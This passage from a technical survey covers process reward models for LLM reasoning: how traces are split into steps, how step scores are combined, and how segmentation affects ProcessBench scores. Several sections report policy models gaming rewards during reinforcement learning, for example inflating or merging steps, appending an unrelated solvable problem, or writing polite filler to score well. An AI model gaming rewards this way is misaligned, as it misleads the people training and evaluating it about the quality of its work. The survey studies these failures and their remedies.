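To get larger steps, the researchers took about 2,000 long chains of thought from open datasets and replaced every line break with a space. A language model then divided the text again by meaning, merging related thoughts, making each step a distinct unit of reasoning, and controlling the number and length of the steps. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resegmented traces taught it to write its own traces in such steps. Xiong and colleagues later did something similar with tags.

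The new steps are very large, averaging about 500 tokens on AIME 2024, where the average trace had 12,908 tokens in 25.8 steps. Even on GSM8K, steps averaged about 340 tokens, more than ten times the size of the blank-line pieces that Xiong and colleagues describe. Labelling therefore takes much less work, but one step can now contain many claims.

A reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, labelled the steps. It received the correct answer and three rules:

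- **Error propagation:** a step that builds on an earlier error, without correcting it or starting a new approach, gets a 0.
- **Error cessation:** a step that corrects an earlier error, or starts a new and sound approach, gets a 1.
- **Final step:** the last step gets a 1 only if its answer matches the correct one.

In one labelled trace, the model has to find which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. In step 5 it computes 4 ÷ 2.5 as 0.625 instead of 1.6, and in step 6 it ranks the runners using the wrong figure. It begins steps 7 and 8 with "Wait" and says it will check, but repeats the error both times. It corrects the error in step 9 and ends with the right runner. Steps 1 to 4 are labelled 1, steps 5 to 8 are labelled 0, and steps 9 to 11 are labelled 1. The word "wait" shows only that a check has begun, so a PRM that rewarded the word itself would have rewarded two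 failed checks here.

Human annotators accepted 96.3% of o1's step judgements, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. The annotators read each model's explanation before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree.

The resulting PRM, with 7 billion parameters and 1.7 million training samples, reached an F1 of 0.828 on single steps. The best of the other PRMs scored 0.768. The other PRMs' precision and recall suggest that accepting every step would score about 0.76, so most of them did little better than that. The new PRM's lead is real but somewhat exaggerated, because the labels for this test came from o1 and human annotators, so the new PRM had already learned the definition of a correct step used in the test.

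In best-of-64, the new PRM raised accuracy on MATH-500 to 81.6%, compared with 77.8% for the next best PRM, and tied with Math-Shepherd on AIME 2024 at 8 of 30 problems. These results provide little evidence about retracted steps, because the researchers ranked solutions by the score of the final step alone. The label for that step depends on the answer, so the PRM works much like an ORM in this test. The lead was smaller in search, which does use the intermediate scores. With eight candidates per step, the new PRM reached 75.0% on MATH-500 and the runner-up reached 74.0%.

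A more direct test cut the training labels off at the first error and kept everything else the same:

| Training labels | MATH-500, best-of-64 | AIME 2024, best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the first error | 78.0% | 6 of 30 |
| Up to the first error, with extra solutions to match the number of labels | 79.2% | 5 of 30 |
| All steps | 79.2% | 7 of 30 |

On MATH-500, labels after the first error helped about as much as the same number of labels from new solutions. Their main benefit seems to be that they provide more useful labels per trace. The small gain over plain truncation may instead arise because truncation removes the final step of most wrong solutions from training, while the test result depends on the final step's score.

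Labelling nearly a million steps with eight rollouts each took about 23,040 hours on A100 processors, and the resulting PRM did worse than one trained on o1's labels for the same solutions (76.0% against 78.6% in best-of-64 on MATH-500). Two completers agreed on only 79% of the step labels in a sample, and they agreed less on longer solutions. A rollout that continues to reason can fix an error or make a new one, and both become more likely when more of the solution is left to write.

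The PRM also works on traces that nobody has split into steps by meaning. The researchers gave it ten traces per AIME 2024 problem from a small DeepSeek model, at most two of them correct. It chose a correct trace for 16 of 30 problems when a script split the traces at words of reflection, and for 15 when the script split them at blank lines. The other PRMs' results also differed by at most one problem. But if the final step's score again decided the choice, most of the step boundaries had little chance to affect these results.

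### Transition words

Asking a language model to divide every trace is slow, so several methods look for words that tend to open a new beat. Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, use such words to train models to reason more briefly. They cite DeepSeek's doubts about PRMs and avoid training one. Their script works as follows:

1. Skip a set number of tokens at the start, where the model usually restates the problem.
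2. Find words such as "wait", "but", "however", "so" and "thus".
3. Put a boundary at the start of the sentence that contains the word.
4. Keep a minimum distance between boundaries.

In the pens trace, "Wait" and "So" would give boundaries before lines 3, 4 and 5, unless the minimum distance removed some of them.

To compute the reward, the script adds the marker that ends the reasoning at each step boundary, so the policy model has to answer at once. It does this several times, and the share of correct answers is the accuracy Aᵢ at that boundary. The reward for a step is the accuracy after it minus the accuracy before it. For retractions, forced answers have a clear advantage over ordinary rollouts because they expose errors that the model might later correct. After line 2 of the pens trace, a model that can keep reasoning might still notice the mistake, but one that has to answer immediately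 will probably give $182.

Most steps leave the accuracy unchanged, which would give the policy model very little to learn from. Yue and colleagues therefore look ahead. If a step changes almost nothing and the first notable change d comes q steps later, within a set limit, the step receives

r = d × γ^q,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. This spreads the blame as well as the credit. Suppose line 1 leaves the accuracy unchanged, line 2 lowers it by 0.8, and γ is 0.7. Line 1 then gets −0.56, although it is correct. If another neutral step lay between the two, line 1 would get −0.39. The reward for a correct line thus depends on the next mistake and on how many boundaries come before it.

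Yue and colleagues report that the method makes outputs much shorter while preserving accuracy, so it evidently works for its purpose. It is less convincing as a way to locate errors, because the look-ahead blurs the differences in accuracy that made errors visible.

### Word lists for each model

*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (November 2026) divides traces with a parser that uses a separate list of transition words for each model. Of the parser's pieces, 91.5% matched GPT-5 Mini's division, 8.4% were too large, and fewer than 0.1% were too small. The average trace had 62 pieces, so about five per trace contained a boundary that the parser had missed.

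Pieces that are too large are the main danger for retractions because they can hide an error together with its correction. The parser merges any piece shorter than 100 characters with the next one, so the whole pens trace, which is barely longer than that, would stay in one piece. The researchers chose this limit to preserve context, which suits their aim of mapping how thoughts depend on each other but would suit a PRM less well.

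The 91.5% also measures agreement with GPT-5 Mini's division into steps, not accuracy, so a parser that matched it perfectly would still repeat GPT-5 Mini's mistakes. The human check in the same paper covers the links between steps, not their boundaries.

The researchers had first tried to split the traces by meaning, without a word list, using sentence embeddings, which represent sentences as lists of numbers that can be compared for similarity. None of the several algorithms they tried gave stable enough boundaries, and the groupings often followed sentence length and stock phrases more than the reasoning. The researchers call the task "underdetermined" because neighbouring sentences can be separate steps, connecting text or fragments of one calculation. This is close to DeepSeek's objection.

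### Tags and operators

Another approach is to label each piece of a trace by what it does. *TRACES* splits the trace at blank lines, then uses a small classifier to give each piece one of 13 tags, such as problem restatement, exploration, verification or final conclusion. The tags don't locate boundaries, but one could get beats by merging neighbouring pieces with the same tag. However, a fragment like "we get:" may be hard to tag.

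In the tagged traces with a correct final answer, the model first reached that answer within the first third of the steps on average. After that point, restatements and definitions became rarer, while verification and conclusions became more common. A PRM trained on every step of such traces will get a large share of its positive labels from checks of an answer the model has already reached. Those labels are easy to predict, and the PRM learns little from them about finding errors.

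In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) derive the categories from the text itself. They collected 44,662 traces from 12 models on 8 sets of problems. They start a new piece at any sentence whose first three words form an opening found in at least 100 traces and three sets of problems. A clustering algorithm then groups the openings by meaning into seven operators, including inferring, hypothesizing and backtracking. Three language models assigned sample pieces to the right operator 70 to 76% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

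The method has the advantage of needing no labelled steps and finding the same operators in every model, but its categories don't match beats very well. "Let me think", "let me check" and "let me verify" all belong to the operator for starting something new, which therefore groups trying with checking. The researchers also chose the number of operators that gave the best agreement with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so that number depends partly on a language model.

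They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify 1,294 cases of backtracking on graduate-level science questions. Of these, 85.4% rechecked a single calculation, fact or claim, 12.8% reopened part of the problem, and only 1.6% abandoned the strategy. The word "wait" is therefore a poor sign of a new approach. A segmenter that aims for one step per approach can ignore most instances of it, but separating errors from corrections requires a cut at nearly all of them.

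The timing of a retraction also matters. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi had the model that wrote the AIME traces rate how strongly each line backtracked. On AIME 2024, with a moderate threshold for counting a line as a backtrack, the first backtrack came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones. In the last twentieth of a trace, 4 to 5% of lines were backtracks in correct traces, compared with 21 to 25% in wrong ones. Wrong traces also had more clusters of backtracks. An early backtrack is compatible with a correct answer, but a run of late ones is a warning sign, even if each looks like a sensible correction. Labels that credit every valid correction equally would not reflect this difference.

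### Scoring whole traces

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, tested PRMs on traces divided by subtask. Their dataset, DeltaBench, contains 1,236 traces from three reasoning models on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. A script cuts each trace at blank lines, and GPT-4 groups the pieces into sections that each deal with one subtask. The average trace has 4,418 tokens in 16 sections, or about 280 tokens per section.

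People then labelled each section separately for correctness, usefulness, reflection and change of strategy. If a section contained an error or a reflection, they also recorded the small step where it began. This solves much of the problem with the pens trace. Lines 2 to 4 could form one section, with an error recorded at its first line and a reflection at its second, keeping both labels. An abandoned approach can count as correct but not useful. The drawback is that this costs about $15 per trace.

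About 68% of the reflections were labeled useless, meaning they did not lead to the right answer, and 27% of the sections were redundant.

The PRMs found few of the errors. The best, a Qwen PRM with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 29.2, while GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to list the faulty sections, reached 40.8. Both figures date from early 2025. The PRMs' F1 scores also depend on an arbitrary threshold, because He and colleagues treated a section as flagged as faulty if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average. With this threshold, a Skywork PRM had an F1 of only 2.2, yet the section it scored lowest was faulty in 31.6% of traces. For the best PRM, that figure was 49.2%. The PRMs could therefore rank sections much better than their F1 scores suggest. Most of them were also trained on shorter steps in tidier solutions, so the test differed from their training data in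 both step size and type of text.

Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, blame that kind of mismatch. Reasoning models write a long trace and then a short, orderly response, and most PRMs have learned only from text like the response. To test this, they cut 59,000 traces at blank lines, averaged a PRM's step scores over each trace, and fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on the 1,000 highest-scoring traces. Selecting traces with Math-Shepherd produced a worse model than selecting them at random on all four test sets. Selecting them with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM produced a much better one, which scored 77.0% on MATH-500 against 68.4% for random traces. Scoring only the final responses raised this to 77.8%. That gain fits their explanation, but it amounts to four problems, far less than the difference between the two PRMs.

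Their own PRM learns from a score that combines each trace step's similarity to the corresponding step of the response, GPT-4o's judgement of the trace step's quality, and how well the trace step follows from the one before. They report average gains of 12.1% when the PRM selects data for fine-tuning, 4.5% in reinforcement learning and 6.3% in best-of-N.

The similarity score is probably unreliable for retracted steps. Zou and colleagues assume that the trace and the response have the same number of steps, but every retraction adds steps to the trace that the response leaves out. The pens trace has five lines, and a clean response would have three. Even if the steps were matched perfectly, the score would compare "96 − 15 = 91" with "96 − 15 = 81", which are nearly the same text, while the valuable line that begins with "Wait" would have no counterpart. GPT-4o's quality score has to make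 up for this, but the formula gives the most weight to whichever of the three scores is highest, so a low quality score counts least when the other two are high.

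## Combining step scores into one reward, and how models exploit the step count

Best-of-N needs a single score per solution, so an aggregation rule has to combine the step scores. For step scores r₁ to rₙ, five rules are common:

- minimum: the lowest of the scores
- product: r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ
- mean: (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n
- last step: rₙ alone
- sum: r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Lightman and colleagues chose among solutions by the product of the step scores, and *VersaPRM* considers the minimum, the last step's score and the mean. Sums are standard in reinforcement learning, where an action normally gets credit for all the rewards that follow it.

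The number of steps affects these rules differently. Six steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.74, while ten such steps have a product of 0.60. The minimum and the mean are 0.95 in both cases, and the sum rises from 5.7 to 9.5. The product can therefore rank a weaker solution higher, since ten steps at 0.96 have a product of 0.66, below that of six steps at 0.95. The mean has the opposite weakness, because good steps dilute a bad one. Nineteen steps at 0.95 and one at 0.05 average 0.905, more than a solution whose steps all score 0.9.

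How step scores are combined also matters in weighted majority voting, which adds up the combined scores of all solutions with the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If step scores are multiplied, two twenty-step solutions that share an answer and score 0.95 on every step total 0.72. A single six-step solution with the same per-step score gets 0.74, so its answer wins.

### How an extra boundary changes each rule

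Suppose a PRM gives the five lines of the faulty pens solution the scores 0.9, 0.95, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 (invented for illustration). If each score depends only on the prefix, dividing the solution by ideas keeps the second, fourth and fifth scores, and leaving it whole keeps only the fifth. The last column gives the condition under which one more boundary leaves the result unchanged:

| Rule | Five lines | Three ideas | One whole | Score needed at the new boundary |
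|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | At least the current minimum |
| Product | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.30 | Exactly 1 |
| Mean | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.30 | Equal to the current mean |
| Last step | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Any |
| Sum | 3.25 | 1.45 | 0.30 | Exactly 0 |

Under the mean, splitting this wrong solution into lines more than doubles its score, and the two lead-ins account for much of the increase. Under the minimum and the product, an extra boundary can lower the score but never raise it. The last-step rule gives the same score however the solution is split because it ignores all the boundaries before the end, which makes the PRM work like an ORM.

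Multiplying step scores is easier to justify if each score concerns only the step's own text, as the probability that the step is correct given that all earlier steps are. If a step with score r is split into parts with scores a and b, the product stays the same when a × b = r, which is the rule for the probability that both parts are correct. Six steps at 0.95, re-cut into ten equal ones, would then score about 0.97 each, and the product would still be 0.74. But a PRM can only score this way if it accounts for how much text a step covers. Training on steps of one size does little to teach this, so finer steps may well still score 0.95.

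Some PRMs label each step correct or incorrect instead of returning a probability, so the mean is the share of correct steps. A solution with three correct steps and one incorrect step scores 0.75. Splitting each correct step into three gives nine correct steps and one incorrect step, which raises the score to 0.90 although the text and its mistake are the same. The score stays the same under a new segmentation only if the new steps are correct in the same proportion as the old ones.

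### When the final step decides

Zhang and colleagues at Qwen examined which step of a solution gets the lowest score. For four released PRMs (Math-Shepherd, a Skywork model and two versions of EurusPRM, which uses implicit rewards), it was the final step in more than 40% of solutions. If every position were equally likely, the final step of a seven-step solution would score lowest 14% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' own released PRMs gave the final step the lowest score much less often than the other four.

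The final step usually contains the answer. When it has the lowest score, that score becomes the score of the whole solution under the minimum and has the largest effect under the product. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such PRMs have shifted from judging the process to judging the outcome, because developers tuned them for best-of-N, which only checks answers. A second test supports this conclusion. On ProcessBench solutions with a right answer but a faulty step, the four PRMs found the error in only 14 to 28% of cases on average, compared with 54% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM.

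The 40% figure alone is weaker evidence of a drift towards outcomes, because a PRM trained on rollouts should give its lowest score at the end of a wrong solution, where the value is zero. Counting only solutions with a correct answer would separate these cases from a real drift. Either way, when the final score is the lowest, moving an earlier boundary does not change the minimum unless the new boundary gets an even lower score.

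Zhang and colleagues recommend different rules for different labels. If the scores are probabilities that steps are correct, they favour the product or the minimum. If the labels come from rollouts, they favour the last step, because each value already reflects everything before it and multiplying values counts the same evidence repeatedly. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of problems when PRMs chose among eight solutions:

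| PRM | Source of labels | Last step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Math-Shepherd data | Rollouts | 65.4% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| RLHFlow-Deepseek 8B | Rollouts | 63.1% | 64.9% | 63.5% |
| Qwen 7B, PRM800K | People | 64.7% | 64.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollouts and judge in agreement | 66.1% | 67.6% | 67.1% |

The first row and the last two fit the recommendation, but the second row contradicts it. When a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, the last step's score also no longer beat the product for the first PRM (69.3% against 69.5%). The argument about values is sound, but it doesn't reliably predict which rule will work best.

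They also tried using the share of correct steps as the reward, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. Accuracy was 65.5%, below the 66.2% of majority voting. The same judge reached 66.6% when it compared solutions in pairs, without counting steps.

### Four rewards built from the same verdicts

Reinforcement learning can create new differences in layout to exploit because it changes how the policy model writes, while best-of-N can only exploit differences already in the samples. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SPARK*, using a framework also called ScalePRM. Their PRM is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned on verifications that another model wrote without access to the correct answers. It explains and judges each step, then gives a verdict on the whole solution.

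The policy model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Rahman and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 113,000 solutions with each step enclosed in tags, so that the tags it generated would set the step boundaries. They then trained it with GRPO on 17,000 problems, sampling 16 solutions per problem.

In the formulas below, y is 1 if the PRM's final verdict is that the solution is right and 0 otherwise, n is the number of steps, and k is the number of steps that the PRM marks correct. A solution's advantage is A = (r − μ)/σ, where r is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The four schemes were:

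1. **Process-aware reward:** r = y. Every token in the solution gets the same advantage A.
2. **Step-augmented reward:** r = 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y.
3. **Selective advantage:** a token keeps the A of the first scheme if A is at least zero and its step is correct, or if A is negative and its step is incorrect. Otherwise it gets 0.
4. **Global step reward:** each correct step gets 1/n and each incorrect step −1/n. A script standardises these rewards over all the steps of all 16 solutions, and each token gets the total from its own step to the end. This makes up 20% of the final advantage, and A makes up the other 80%.

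Solutions also had to follow a strict format, with one final answer and nothing after it. Without that rule, the policy model learned to append an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the PRM gave the whole text the maximum score.

Selective advantage averaged 44.0% accuracy on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The global step reward reached 41.19% and the process-aware reward 41.13%, while the step-augmented reward did worst. Rewarding correct final answers with no PRM gave 38%.

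Selective advantage's lead is not very reliable. The two AIME competitions have only 30 problems each but make up two thirds of the average, so a three-point gap could come from fewer than three problems. Elsewhere in the paper, the process-aware reward averages 44.3% on the same three sets over 16 attempts per problem. The process-aware reward offers a more informative comparison with the other two rewards. It uses no step verdicts directly, yet it did about as well as the global step reward and better than the step-augmented one.

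### Splitting steps to raise the share

Under the step-augmented reward, the policy model learned to split simple operations into many small steps, and training reward rose along with the average number of steps. Rahman and colleagues call this step inflation. They illustrate it with a problem that asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The policy model solved it in 19 steps after 80 training updates and used 39 steps after 270 updates.

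The early solution rewrites 97 in base b as 9b + 7 in a single step. The later one uses three steps to introduce the number, write the expression, and simplify it. Both solutions reach the right answer, 70. The extra steps are nearly impossible to get wrong, so adding them is a safe way to get more "correct" verdicts.

Raising the share of correct steps from 0.75 to 0.90 adds only 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 to the reward, but GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so even this small difference can have a large effect. Suppose all 16 solutions to a hard problem are wrong, and half score 0.30 while the other half, with more finely divided steps, score 0.36. The mean is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.03, so the advantages are −1 and +1. A group with eight right and eight wrong solutions under the process-aware reward gives the same advantages, so on problems the policy model can't solve, GRPO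 reinforces splitting steps as strongly as it would reinforce solving the problem.

Selective advantage also caused step inflation when Rahman and colleagues used it without step penalties. They explain that the PRM performed poorly on long solutions and marked few of their steps incorrect, so most tokens kept their advantage and the selection had almost no effect. By their formula, this holds for solutions with a positive advantage, but when the advantage is negative, tokens in steps marked correct get 0, so nearly all the text goes unpenalized. Long solutions that the PRM misjudges therefore get full credit when they succeed and very little penalty when they fail, which gives the model a strong incentive to write more steps.

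### Putting everything in one step

The global step reward had the opposite effect. Without step penalties, the policy model learned to put its whole solution inside a single pair of tags. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the division by n. A correct one-step solution gets a step reward of 1, while each step of a correct ten-step solution gets 0.1.

The bias comes from standardising each step's reward before adding. Division alone can't explain it, because ten rewards of 0.1 also add up to 1. In a group with just these two solutions, both fully correct, the 11 step rewards have a mean of 2/11, or 0.18, and a standard deviation of 0.26. The single step lies 0.82 above the mean, which gives an advantage of about +3.2. Each of the ten steps lies 0.08 below the mean, which standardises to about −0.32, and adding these from the first step to the last gives about −3.2. The two solutions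 get opposite advantages only because they have different numbers of tags.

The PRM also failed to correct for this. It still tried to split the text inside the single pair of tags into smaller steps, but it usually marked the first one correct, and that judgment became the reward for the whole solution.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found the same behaviour with a different kind of boundary. Their PRM scored steps separated by blank lines. In one version of their training, they subtracted a baseline b from every step reward, where b was the average step reward in the other solutions to the same problem. A solution with n steps and a total reward of R then gets R − n × b. If R is 0.6 and b is 0.1, a three-step solution gets 0.3 and a nine-step solution gets −0.3.

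The policy model responded by avoiding blank lines. In one example, it writes a long solution to a geometry problem using only single line breaks, so the script treats the whole solution as one step. The solution wrongly assumes the triangle has a right angle when placing it in coordinates, and gets √545 instead of 30. A PRM that scored each line might have located that mistake.

### Credit based on the worst step

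Cheng and colleagues blame much of the trouble with PRMs in reinforcement learning on sums. Under the usual rule, the credit for step t is the sum of all rewards from t onwards. They replace it with the minimum, in a method called PURE. If step w has the lowest reward in the solution, their rule is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) for t ≤ w, and Gₜ = 0 for t > w.

Steps after the worst one get nothing because they can't change the minimum. For the five scores of the pens solution, the two rules give this credit:

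| Line | Score | Sum of later rewards | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 3.25 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 2.35 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The sum gives the most credit to the first lead-in, mainly because many steps follow it. Splitting that lead-in into two pieces that each score 0.9 would raise its credit to 4.15 under the sum but change nothing under the minimum.

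In practice, Cheng and colleagues approximate the minimum by multiplying each reward by a weight,

e^(−rᵢ/T) / ∑ⱼ e^(−rⱼ/T),

and then adding the results as usual. The smaller T is, the more weight falls on the lowest reward. They use T = 0.1. One step at 0.2 among ten at 0.9 then gives a total of 0.21, which is close to the true minimum. Among a hundred steps at 0.9 it gives 0.26, so very long traces could still gain a little by adding good steps.

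One study trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models. When the reward was the sum of the step scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. The model being trained learned to write plans without carrying them out, because the PRM scored planning steps higher than attempts at a solution. In one example, seven numbered steps describe how to simplify a trigonometric expression, and none of them calculates anything. By update 80, one model's average accuracy on five sets of problems had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. When the reward was the minimum step score instead, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates and the same model reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% it reached when rewarded only for correct answers.

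Taking the minimum step score as the reward removes the incentive to split steps but not the incentive to merge them, because each additional step is another chance of a low score. If a PRM wrongly gives 5% of correct steps a low score, a correct five-step solution has a 23% chance of containing at least one, and a ten-step solution has a 40% chance. The faulty pens solution's minimum also rises, from 0.20 to 0.30, when it is left whole.

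The runs that relied only on the PRM eventually failed in a related way. At update 270, the PRM's rewards rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The policy model had started to write "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues point out that a PRM scores each step from the text up to that point, without information about whether a solution will follow. A polite remark contains no error, so it can score well as the only step.

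### Process rewards that gave no useful signal

In other cases, step rewards don't help. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, trained three small Qwen models on two sets of synthetic puzzles. In one set, the model works out the price of a dish from a chain of statements about other dishes. In the other, it decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. About half the puzzles have a missing or altered link, in which case the model should recognise that no conclusion follows.

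One study divided the reasoning at sentence ends, line breaks and step tags. It computed step rewards using a language-model judge, a script that checked intermediate values, and rules based on entropy. It also varied how these were combined with the reward for the final answer. None of these designs gave the models a useful signal on either set of puzzles, at any model size.

The price puzzles have unusually clear steps, because the prompt asks for one new price per step and a script can check each one. Poor step boundaries therefore seem unlikely to be the main cause of this result. With GRPO alone, all three models ended up answering "Unknown" to every price puzzle, which is right half the time. Adding one correct worked solution to each group raised accuracy to between 61% and 99%, which suggests that the models had rarely found a correct line of reasoning for any reward to reinforce.

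Liu and colleagues also found that a plausible reward for one set of puzzles didn't carry over to the other. They describe these attempts in a short appendix without figures, so we can learn from them that step rewards can be hard to design, but little about which step boundaries are better.

### Why the policy model's boundaries are part of what it optimises

We can treat a solution as a pair (x, b), where x is the reasoning and b is the set of marks that divide it into steps. The policy model writes both, and the reward R(x, b) can depend on both. Reinforcement learning makes high-reward text more likely, whatever the reason for the reward. If two solutions contain the same reasoning but one has more blank lines and a higher reward, training will teach the policy model to write blank lines. This requires only some variation in layout among the samples, and the policy model need not represent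 the scoring rule.

The incentive disappears if R(x, b) is the same for every b, or if the policy model can't affect b. Most remedies try to meet one of these conditions.

A step penalty instead tries to cancel the gain from splitting. Under the step-augmented reward, one additional correct step raises the reward by

0.4 × (n − k) / (n(n + 1)).

Splitting a step raises the reward by 0.02 for a solution with three correct steps out of four, but by only about 0.005 for one with 15 out of 20. A fixed penalty of 0.01 per step would remove the incentive to split steps in the second solution but not the first. Splitting gains nothing in a fully correct solution, so any penalty encourages the policy model to merge steps. Rahman and colleagues found both kinds of exploitation in runs without step penalties, so penalties evidently help, but they have to be tuned to the reward. A target range for the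 number of steps might be safer, though problems of different difficulty need different ranges.

A more direct approach is to stop letting the policy model decide where steps begin and end. A script could cut the text after a fixed number of tokens, or a separate model could divide it by meaning. Adding tags or blank lines would then no longer create extra steps. The policy model could still add steps by writing more text, and if the reward is the share of steps that are correct, correct filler would still raise the reward. Filler uses more tokens than a blank line, so a length penalty can limit it.

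The strongest fix is a reward whose total doesn't depend on where the step boundaries fall. Changes in value have this property, as do token rewards summed over the whole solution. If the PRM predicts the value of each prefix and a script subtracts neighbouring values, the intermediate values cancel in the total even when the predictions are wrong. But if the PRM predicts each change directly, its errors may not cancel, and a policy model can gain reward from small overestimates by adding steps. Cheng and colleagues fixed their baseline in a similar way, by averaging over a fixed maximum number of tokens instead of over steps.

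Rewards for correct final answers limit the damage from any loophole that remains. Cheng and colleagues gave the policy model these rewards on about 800 randomly chosen problems and used the PRM on all 8,000. Training remained stable, and their best model averaged 53.3%, five points more than with answer rewards alone. Nearly all of that lead comes from nine problems in one 40-problem competition set, but combining the two rewards also gained 2.7 and 3.8 points with the other two starting models.

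This protection depends on the balance between the two rewards. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards, training collapsed at update 365. Long, repetitive responses that still ended in a correct answer had appeared only four updates earlier, and neither the answer check nor the PRM penalised the repetition. Someone tracking only average accuracy would have had little warning. Logging the number of steps and tokens per solution during training adds almost no overhead, and in Rahman and colleagues' experiments, the step count moved steadily in one direction as the policy model learned to exploit it.

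## Testing how much segmentation changes measured accuracy

A policy model can raise its reward by changing the number of steps, and the number of steps can also change a benchmark score even when the PRM stays the same. Segmentation most affects tests of finding the first wrong step, because the answer is a step number. Scores on ProcessBench, the usual test of this kind, therefore depend on how its solutions were divided into steps.

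### How ProcessBench gets its steps

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Splitting the solutions at blank lines gave steps of very uneven size, so a script replaced every line break with a space, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct inserted new blank lines between steps. The model changed the wording in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and Zheng and colleagues dropped any solution whose final answer had changed.

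Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics then marked the earliest wrong step or recorded that there was none. One problem is to find an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The first step of the solution states that cosine repeats every 360°, the second correctly reduces 568° to 208°, and the third uses a false identity, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so the first error is at step 3. The experts had hesitated over hard problems without a reference solution, so they were given one, unlike the annotators of PRM800K.

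Three experts marked each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same answer. About 30% of solutions were excluded because no three experts agreed. On Omni-MATH, the first three experts agreed on 80.1% of the remaining correct solutions but only 47.8% of the faulty ones. Part of this gap is expected, because experts who think a solution is faulty can still disagree about where the error is.

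How a solution is divided into steps affects whether it stays in the benchmark. Suppose two experts place the error in line 3, two in line 4 and one in line 5. If each line is a step, too few experts agree and the solution is dropped. If lines 3 and 4 formed one step, four experts would agree and the solution would stay. Larger steps would probably have kept more of the errors that are hard to locate on a single line.

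### The score and what a guess is worth

To test a PRM, a script takes the first step that scores below a threshold as the predicted error. Gan and colleagues, for example, use a threshold of 0.5. If no step falls below it, the prediction is "no error". Let a be the share of faulty solutions in which the PRM finds exactly the right step, and b the share of correct solutions that it accepts. The score is their harmonic mean:

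F = 2ab / (a + b).

ProcessBench calls this harmonic mean F1, but as Xiong and colleagues point out, it differs from the standard F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The harmonic mean is low unless both shares are high. For example, for the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on Math-Shepherd's data, a was 4.0% and b was 95.0% on Omni-MATH. The ordinary average of a and b is 49.5%, while the harmonic mean is 7.7%.

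Someone who knows that the pens solution is wrong and guesses at random which step contains the error has a one in five chance of being right if each of the five lines is a step, and a one in three chance if each of the three ideas is a step. If the whole solution is one step, the guess is always right.

ProcessBench is a little harder to guess because "no error" is also a possible answer. Suppose a guesser gives that answer with probability q and otherwise picks one of n steps at random. Then b = q and a = (1 − q)/n. The score is highest when q = 1/(1 + √n), which gives

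F = 2 / (1 + √n)².

| Steps per solution | Chance of guessing the position of a known error | Best score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50.0 |
| 3 | 33% | 26.8 |
| 5 | 20% | 19.1 |
| 9 | 11% | 12.5 |
| 16 | 6% | 8.0 |

Solutions average about five steps on GSM8K and about nine on OlympiadBench, so the score from guessing falls from about 19 to about 12.5 between them. This explains only a small part of the drop in most PRMs' scores. A 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, for example, fell from 70.8 to 22.9. But RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B scored 13.8 on OlympiadBench, hardly better than guessing. The true score from guessing is somewhat higher than the formula gives, because solutions vary in length and many errors come early, which a guesser could exploit.

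### Why merging steps cannot lower the score

Suppose we merge neighbouring steps and translate a PRM's existing predictions into the new numbering. Let m(i) be the merged step that contains the original step i. If the first error is in step e and the PRM predicted step p, the new first-error position is m(e) and the new prediction is m(p). There are three cases:

- If p = e, then m(p) = m(e), and the correct prediction stays correct.
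- If p and e differ but are in the same merged step, the wrong prediction becomes correct.
- If p and e are in different merged steps, or the PRM predicted "no error", the wrong prediction stays wrong.

So merging can raise *a* but not lower it. It doesn't change *b*, because a correct solution with no flagged steps still has none after merging, and one with a flagged step still has one. Since *F* increases with *a*, merging cannot lower *F*.

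In the pens solution, the error is in line 4, so a PRM that flags line 3 ("Remove the 15 given away:") is wrong by one line when each line counts as a step. The three-idea division puts lines 3 and 4 in the same step, which makes the same prediction correct.

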